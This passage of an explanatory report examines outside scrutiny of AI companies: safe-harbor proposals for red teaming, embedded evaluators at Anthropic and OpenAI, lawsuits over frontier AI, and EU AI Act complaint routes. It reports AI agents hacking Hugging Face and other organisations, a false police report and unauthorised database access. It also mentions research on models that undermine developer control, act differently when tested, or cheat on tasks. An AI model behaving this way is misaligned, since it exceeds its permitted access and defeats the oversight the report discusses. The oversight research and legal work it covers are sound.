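Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Facebook also pointed to its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but an FTC official wrote that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook had some reason for caution, since an academic's app had harvested data on tens of millions of its users for the political consultancy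 Cambridge Analytica. Even so, the company under study alone had decided which research was acceptable. Facebook never sued, so no court has ruled on whether it was entitled to shut the researchers out.

X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, in 2023 after it reported that hate speech was spreading on the platform. X said that CCDH had collected posts in breach of X's terms and used another organisation's login to a monitoring service, and that advertisers had left as a result. X did not sue for defamation, which would have raised the question of whether the reports were true. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish CCDH for its speech, and X appealed.

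Governments can add to the pressure. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa restrictions on people it accused of pushing American platforms to censor, including Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Ahmed is a permanent resident of the United States, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

X lost its lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in the trial court, but CCDH still had to pay for a defence and spend months on the case. A small group that wants to test a chatbot for bias has to consider the money and time a lawsuit would take, even if it expects to win.

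### Protection for testers, and somewhere to report

In 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, if they test in good faith and follow rules for protecting users and disclosing what they find. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. More than 300 people signed a letter supporting the idea of a safe harbor.

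The second promise is harder to keep, because a tester and an attacker may type the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted organisations could vouch for testers in advance. This would work well for a doctoral student, but a welfare claimants' group with no university ties would need to find someone willing to vouch for it. The scheme could therefore reproduce the credentials test that Collins and Evans wanted to replace.

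The safe harbour still depends largely on each company's own policy. OpenAI had already promised not to sue security researchers, and it extended the promise to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI testers from a law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the testers' problems came mainly from the companies' control over accounts, which that law does not govern. The office reviews such exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

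A tester who finds a fault also needs somewhere to report it. Software companies have long had procedures for this, and many pay people who report security bugs. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI needs similar procedures for a wider range of flaws. It proposes a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports from anyone, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer whose models might share the fault.

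Several AI companies already pay for reports of certain safety failures, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires the state to let members of the public report critical safety incidents involving frontier models. The law defines these incidents narrowly, around catastrophic harm and loss of control, so bad advice about housing would not qualify. The companies' reward programmes also tend to cover only specified faults.

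### Access by agreement and access by law

Testers need more than a customer account to answer some questions, such as those about uplift. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave some selected testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, or the text of a model's reasoning. Others reviewed OpenAI's methods instead of running their own tests. For the downloadable gpt-oss models, outside reviewers recommended changes to an expensive experiment that few of them could have repeated. OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

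In return, testers signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. Contract extracts that OpenAI released with the post show that the terms of the agreement were also confidential. OpenAI said it checked publications for confidentiality and accuracy and never made payment depend on the results. Even if so, a reader of an approved report could not tell what the tester had wanted to include.

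METR negotiated a broader arrangement with four companies in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version. Because METR studied companies rather than single products, it could also examine models that nobody outside the companies had used.

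The European Union gives researchers access by law, though mainly to social media and other online platforms. Since October 2025, its Digital Services Act has let researchers apply for internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study risks to society. They must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work and disclose who funds it. Non-profits that do research for a public cause can qualify.

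A national regulator decides who gets the data. A platform can object that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and can propose an alternative. The regulator then rules on the objection. A separate provision covers data that is already public. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

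The rule covers an AI system only if it is part of a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold for designation. Designation would let researchers apply for data about how the feature affects the public, but probably not for access inside the company while it trains a model.

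### Evaluators inside the company

In his September plan, Amodei promised that "embedded" evaluators at Anthropic would have access like an employee's. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it said it would show the evidence to evaluators and let them share their conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four participating organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

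Both companies chose their own evaluators. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected internal tests and records of earlier runs |
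| What the company can keep out of the report | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, and anything known only from staff unless OpenAI confirms it | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

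That power mattered within three weeks, when METR published its 5 November estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on the estimate, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

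METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason could be safety, commercial interest or both, and readers can't tell which applies to a given redaction. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say which important evidence was missing. The public therefore knows what METR thinks and roughly how much it has to take on trust, but an outside expert who doubts the estimate can check only part of it.

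At OpenAI, Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

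The rules on talking to staff are stricter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The confirmation requirement protects the company against rumours. But an employee who wants to raise a concern quietly cannot use this route, because management will learn about the contact before the evaluators hear the details.

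In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves each staff member Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access, though Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

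Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of the four organisations but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He is right about that, since one of the evaluators has said it does not have the promised access. The terms are still better than those OpenAI described a year earlier, when testers needed its approval for anything they published.

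### Who pays

METR takes no payment for any of its risk assessments. Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the November report, and has provided the embedded team with equipment and workspace. Transluce also declined payment, while OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Both METR and Transluce therefore need money from elsewhere. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which few organisations could match.

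Two other arrangements look more like business partnerships. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would test Claude and its safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it sells services that use Claude, under a partnership the two announced in December 2025. It would lose business if its evaluators found that its clients should not trust Claude.

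Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't sold. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with a buyer that might pay that much.

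### Who is not on the lists

The two lists consist of non-profit evaluators and research groups, a large consultancy and a technology company. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Neither list includes a civil-rights group, a consumer organisation, a trade union or a patients' association.

As a tester, Hugging Face would be hard to accuse of favoring Anthropic, because its co-founder Thomas Wolf signed the November statement against the company, but it is also a competitor. Transluce's work at OpenAI covers deception, manipulation and models that cheat on their tasks. Some of its other research is about child safety, which makes it the closest match to consumer groups' concerns.

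Anthropic says it made this choice because evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models. That requirement is fair for judging whether a model hides its abilities, and few consumer groups could meet it. But other questions need different expertise. OpenAI's records could help show how often ChatGPT fails to recognize when a teenager is in crisis, and a clinician working with an engineer would be better placed to study that than a specialist in deceptive models.

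Civil-rights groups could take part without working inside OpenAI. They could choose some of the questions for an embedded evaluator to answer, as long as they could see the method and object to it. The evaluator could check, for example, how often a filter blocks African American English and whether anyone had reported the problem. Both companies have directed their evaluators mainly towards alignment, safeguards and dangerous abilities, so anyone who wants to know about discrimination still has to test the product from outside, with an account the company can close.

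### What closeness costs

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need to work inside AI companies. They have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. By then the model may have been in use inside the company for months, and some of the worst failures could happen there. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testers can't learn about those by questioning the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo says that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development and that testing the final version could not have caught it.

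The newsletter writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few people to check Anthropic, is too close to it and has no powers that Anthropic can't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated, would probably disqualify METR.

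METR disclosed both the ties and the redactions, and friendship does not make a measurement wrong. Its November report also led some people to call for new regulation, but the report is a poor test of METR's independence because investors may be pleased to learn that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast. A finding that Anthropic had broken one of its own safety promises would be a better test.

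A company's power to withdraw access is the more serious problem. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR needs the company's consent to stay, and an evaluator that hopes to return next year has a reason to phrase its criticism gently. Transluce expects to do a larger assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, and it will write its first report while the terms of that assessment are still unsettled.

Outside testers also lack information that insiders have. GAO was independent of the companies and could publish an embarrassing result, but it could not say why the safeguards had failed. Two companies deleted parts of its chat history. Someone inside could have looked up whether this was on purpose or by mistake, but GAO could not tell, according to Brinsa.

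Evaluators can have close access to a company's systems without depending on the company. A regulator could choose the evaluators and set their terms, as European regulators do when researchers ask for platform data, and the company would have to let in people it had not picked. The industry's planned standards body would not give evaluators this independence, because the companies would run it.

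## Who may complain, sue or help write the rules

Suing is one of the few ways an outsider can force an AI company to answer. OpenAI can refuse to give a document to an evaluator working inside the company, but a court can order OpenAI to hand it over. A company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. If the judge lets the case continue, each side can demand records from the other and question witnesses under oath. But the outsider must first show a right to bring the case, which depends heavily on the court and on who is suing.

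### Injury, causation and redress

The US Constitution limits federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court's test for legal standing, set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), has three parts:

- The person suing has a concrete, personal injury that has already happened or is imminent.
- The defendant's conduct probably caused it.
- A ruling in the person's favour would probably help.

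In *Lujan*, campaigners objected to American funding of projects abroad that threatened endangered animals. Two of them had visited the animals' habitats and hoped to go back some day, but they had no definite plans. The Court found that this was not enough to give them standing.

Derek Mobley, the job applicant who is suing Workday, fits the test well. Losing a job opportunity is a concrete injury, he alleges that Workday's software caused it, and a court could award him money or order changes. At the start of a case, a judge generally assumes that plausible factual claims are true, so Mobley could sue before he had any hiring figures.

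The test is harder to meet for people whom a company has misjudged without any visible result. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, wrongly marked thousands of Americans as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names resembled names on a government list. In 2021 the Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. Another 6,332 people had the same error in their files, but the Court held that they lacked standing to claim damages because nobody outside the company had seen it.

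A group that fears an AI catastrophe has trouble with all three parts of the standing test. It can't say when the catastrophe will come or whose model will cause it, and an order against American developers would not stop Chinese ones. It matters less that everyone shares the danger, since the Court has accepted widespread injuries as long as they are concrete.

Spending money to guard against a feared harm does not help much either. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law, and some had paid to travel abroad rather than use the phone. The Supreme Court held that the harm they feared was not "certainly impending", and that people can't create standing by paying for precautions against such harm. In 2024 it also denied standing to medical groups that had spent money opposing the government's rules on an abortion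 drug.

These limits stop judges from deciding general policy questions that a legislature could settle. Somebody can usually still sue once the harm has happened, but the limits work badly for human extinction because no one would be left to bring a case.

### Lost money in California

The constitutional limit does not apply to state courts. California's unfair-competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, once let anyone sue on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by threatening car repair shops and restaurants over trivial violations and then asking for settlements. In 2004 voters approved Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice they are suing over.

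A small loss is enough to sue. In 2011 California's Supreme Court let buyers sue over locks with a misleading "Made in U.S.A." label because they said they would not have bought the locks without it. A man who sued Anthropic in June 2026 is in a similar position. He says the company's more expensive Claude subscriptions allow much less use than advertised (Mealey's, *Man Claims Anthropic’s Upgraded Subscriptions Don’t Provide Advertised Access*, 2026).

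Campaign groups rarely buy the product they object to, but a 2023 decision gave them another route to standing. The California Medical Association had spent at least 200 hours of staff time helping doctors respond to an insurer's referral policy, and the court counted that time as a loss. The court required the work to serve the group's existing mission and excluded time spent preparing the lawsuit. A federal court would probably be stricter, particularly since the 2024 ruling on the medical groups.

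### Four nonprofits against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits used California's law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco. They were Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want the judge to forbid the five developers from building or releasing any system more capable than their best on the day of the filing. They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable models on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

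Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. That resembles the medical association's injury, so they have a reasonable chance of establishing standing. They will still have to connect the spending to particular practices. This may be hardest for the Alliance for Secure AI, which can't easily say that AI diverted it from its work because its purpose is to warn about AI.

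Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists past incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian health database. These injuries are concrete, but the police and the Australian government suffered them, not the four groups.

The complaint relies on the developers' own words as evidence of the larger danger. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The complaint states that, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong" about this danger.

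This puts the companies' lawyers in an awkward position, because they may want to argue that the danger is too speculative for a court to consider when their clients have told the public and investors that it is serious. The two positions are compatible, since a one-in-four chance of disaster deserves attention even if nobody knows when it would happen. But the companies would have to explain in public how both can be true, which they have not had to do when critics quoted them.

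Even with standing, the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge to halt the work of five companies, and California courts sometimes decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers urge caution about suing before a disaster. The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no response from the defendants and no ruling.

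AI users in Florida and California had sued in September for nearly the opposite reason. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The injury they claim is that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. They say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

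Antitrust law lets people who have lost money through an illegal agreement claim three times their loss. The subscribers may have trouble proving that there was an agreement, since several executives can support a slowdown without making a deal. They may also have trouble proving that it reduced the value of their subscriptions. But courts are familiar with the kind of injury they claim. A paying chatbot subscriber can therefore have an easier route into court than someone who thinks the next version could kill them.

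### Officials who need no injury

Matthew Platkin, the lawyer who filed the nonprofits' case, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. State attorneys general can usually enforce consumer-protection laws without showing an injury of their own, because they sue on behalf of the state or its people. Several have sued OpenAI in 2026.

| Who sued | Main accusation | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June | OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children | No new models without outside oversight (requested in September) |
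| Eight states, October | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | Financial penalties, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they follow human values |
| California, November | OpenAI made deceptive promises about safety and endangered the public | Changes to its practices, penalties and the surrender of profits |

Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), which also describes the eight states' demands.

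In these cases, a judge who can't decide whether an AI system is safe may still be able to decide whether OpenAI did what it told the public it was doing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, that delay is strong evidence that it broke the promise.

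Some of the other accusations will be much harder to prove. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs blames ChatGPT for mass shootings, suicides, the humiliation of professionals and users' loss of critical thinking. A chat log might show what a shooter asked, but proving that a state's residents now think less clearly would require evidence from outside the logs.

Suing over deception punishes broken promises more readily than danger. A company that had never claimed to watch its tests closely would be harder to sue, so cautious lawyers may advise companies to promise less. California therefore also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injures them in some special way, but the attorney general can sue without showing such an injury.

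In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state was singling out one company for a problem every major laboratory had identified. He listed improvements since the attack, including stronger safeguards and independent reports. These points support a law covering the whole industry, which OpenAI says it wants, but they don't address the accusation that the company's earlier promises were false.

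The Federal Trade Commission does not need an injury to act either. It can investigate when it suspects unfair or deceptive business practices, and demand documents before accusing anyone. In September it confirmed an inquiry into AI companies, and on 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for records of safety incidents, according to reports that Bot Mutiny summarises.

People without legal standing can ask these officials to act. Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026) reports that in August 2026 more than a dozen civil-society groups asked the FTC to investigate AI companies that buy books and destroy them to scan the pages. The FTC can decline such a request without publicly explaining why, and private citizens can't enforce the FTC's main law. In most states, by contrast, voters can remove an attorney general who ignores them, though an elected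 attorney general may also pick cases for their publicity.

### Complaints under Europe's AI Act

Under Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national agency that checks products on sale. Complainants don't have to be experts or to have been harmed. A tenants' association could complain about a chatbot's housing advice even if none of its members had used the chatbot.

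But the association would get less than a person who sues. The authority must take complaints into account in its work and follow its own procedures for handling them, but the article does not require an investigation or a reasoned reply. Europe's data-protection law is more generous, letting people go to court if a regulator fails to deal with their complaint or tells them nothing about it for three months.

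Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. A European applicant in Mobley's position could ask the employer what part the software had played. The explanation would cover only that applicant's case, so it might not reveal a pattern of discrimination.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and fewer people have a formal right to complain about them. Article 89 gives that right to "downstream providers", the companies that build a model into their own products. A business selling a housing chatbot could complain to the Commission about the model inside it, but tenants who got bad advice from the chatbot have no equivalent right.

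Article 90 lets a scientific panel send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. The Commission chooses the panel's members for their expertise and requires them to be independent of AI developers. Europe's whistleblower rules protect employees who report breaches of the act. Anyone else can write to the Commission, but the act doesn't require a response.

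Under the act, affected people can thus raise concerns about products, but mostly businesses and experts can raise them about models. This makes some sense for questions such as whether a model can help design a virus, but less for discrimination, which may begin in the model and which users are often the first to notice.

The Commission can also act without a complaint. Its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their agents hacked outside organisations. However, Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to those incidents.

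### Groups in European courts

A person who asks the EU's own courts to overturn an EU law or decision usually has to show that it affects them directly and individually. The rule dates from 1963, when a German clementine importer named Plaumann challenged a decision about import duty. The court refused to hear the case because anyone could import clementines, so the decision had not singled him out.

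In 2021 the court applied the same rule to reject a case brought by families from several countries, who said the EU's climate targets were too weak. The families argued that climate change affects each person differently, but the court held that this did not set them apart from everyone else. Under this rule, a case over the danger of extinction from AI would probably be rejected too, because a danger to everyone does not give any individual standing.

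The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, found a way around this problem in 2024. Four older Swiss women and their association complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court rejected the women's individual complaints but heard the association's, because it lawfully represented people at risk and existed to defend them. The court confined this approach to climate change, so a group complaining about AI could not simply rely on it.

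Dutch law already let groups sue on behalf of others, which determined who could challenge SyRI, the national system for detecting welfare fraud. SyRI combined data from government bodies on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and debts, and flagged people for possible investigation. The government kept the risk model secret, saying fraudsters would otherwise change their behaviour. It didn't routinely tell people the system had flagged them, so an individual would probably not have known to sue.

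Several civil-society organisations brought the case, including human rights and privacy groups and a national council representing benefit recipients. The trade union federation FNV joined them. They were challenging the legislation behind SyRI, so they did not have to find someone the system had wrongly flagged.

On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but said the law gave too little protection against intrusion. Neither the judges nor the people flagged by the risk model could check how it worked or whether it discriminated against poorer people and migrants. The government did not appeal.

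Like ProPublica in the COMPAS dispute, the groups had no access to the system's workings, but in The Hague that secrecy was an important reason the government lost. The ruling was about a government's duty to justify intruding on its citizens, so a court would not treat a private company in exactly the same way. It still shows that a court can hear a group with no inside data and require those who have it to justify themselves.

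### Writing Europe's code of practice

Most people affected by AI will never sue, but they might influence the rules companies must follow. The largest recent attempt to involve them was the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements.

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people registered at the start. They came from AI developers, other businesses, universities, civil-society groups, and authors' and publishers' organisations. They could join online meetings and send written comments on three drafts.

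Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave developers privileged access. They said everyone else mostly had to type questions in the large meetings and vote on which ones the chairs should answer.

When it announced the process, the Commission had said that the chairs needed to hear directly from developers because the code was mainly addressed to them, and that the other participants would receive minutes. Developers do know best whether a proposed test is possible, but the same meeting also lets them argue that a test is too expensive, when people who only read the minutes later can't contradict them. The other participants therefore lack the equal right of reply that a legitimate decision needs.

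Some of this inequality was already in the AI Act. Under Article 56, the Commission may invite developers "to participate" in drawing up codes, while civil-society groups, universities and others "may support the process".

Civil-society groups objected most to a change in how the drafts treated large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft included it among the risks that developers of the most advanced models would have to assess. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks they could consider. Reporters Without Borders left the process that month, saying that the draft did nothing to protect people's access to reliable news.

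Both sides could cite the act. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, which arguably excludes discrimination because much simpler programs can discriminate too. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. The chairs could have narrowed the list because of the wording alone, so the timing does not prove that lobbying caused the change.

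The final code restored part of what the groups had lost. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide whether those are serious enough to count. A company could therefore consider discrimination and decide that it has no further work to do on that risk.

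The code also requires independent outside evaluation of many advanced models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Developers have to publish only summaries of their safety reports, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The Commission gets the full reports, so civil-society groups have to trust it to notice what the summaries leave out.

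Developers did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But being able to refuse probably helped them during the drafting, because a voluntary code is of little use if no major developer signs it. AIDS activists once had similar leverage over researchers, but civil-rights groups had less over the code because they could not stop it from taking effect by walking out.

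### The cost of taking part

An open invitation to help write the rules is less useful to a group that has no staff available to take part. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites collections of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 related international standards. A large company can hire specialists to follow the ones that matter to its business, but a small charity has to choose a few, often without knowing where the important decision will be made.

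Faveri and colleagues advise civil-society groups, including on participation and resources. But of the ten people on their advisory group, two worked for Microsoft and none worked for a consumer or civil-rights organisation. Google's charitable arm funded the project. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but it shows that civil-society groups can be left out even of research on how to include them.

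Helping to write technical standards is especially demanding because committees may work on one for years. A standard's details can decide what a law requires in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked at 143 members of the European committee writing standards for the AI Act and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies and about one in ten from civil society. The group had a motive to look for this result, but members' employers are fairly easy to check. A head count understates the difference if company staff attend as part of their jobs while campaigners fit the meetings around other work.

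A government can collect many opinions without solving this problem. The White House received more than 8,700 comments when it asked the public about its AI plan in 2025, according to Faveri and colleagues. Many people had time to write once, but the count doesn't measure how many could analyse a draft, return for the next meeting and notice when a paragraph was missing.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores countries on three main parts, one of which is civil-society work. It also scores whether governments have formal ways to include civil-society groups in AI policy. Comparable scores could embarrass a government that has no formal way to include them. But a country can score well for having a consultation body even if that body never changes a rule, so the index would be more informative alongside a record of which objections led to changes.

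Paying groups to take part would address the cost more directly. California already does this when its Public Utilities Commission sets the price of electricity. A consumer group that could not otherwise afford to participate can claim its costs if it made a substantial contribution to the decision, and the commission must describe that contribution in writing. The money arrives only after the decision, so the group still needs enough savings to pay its experts until then.
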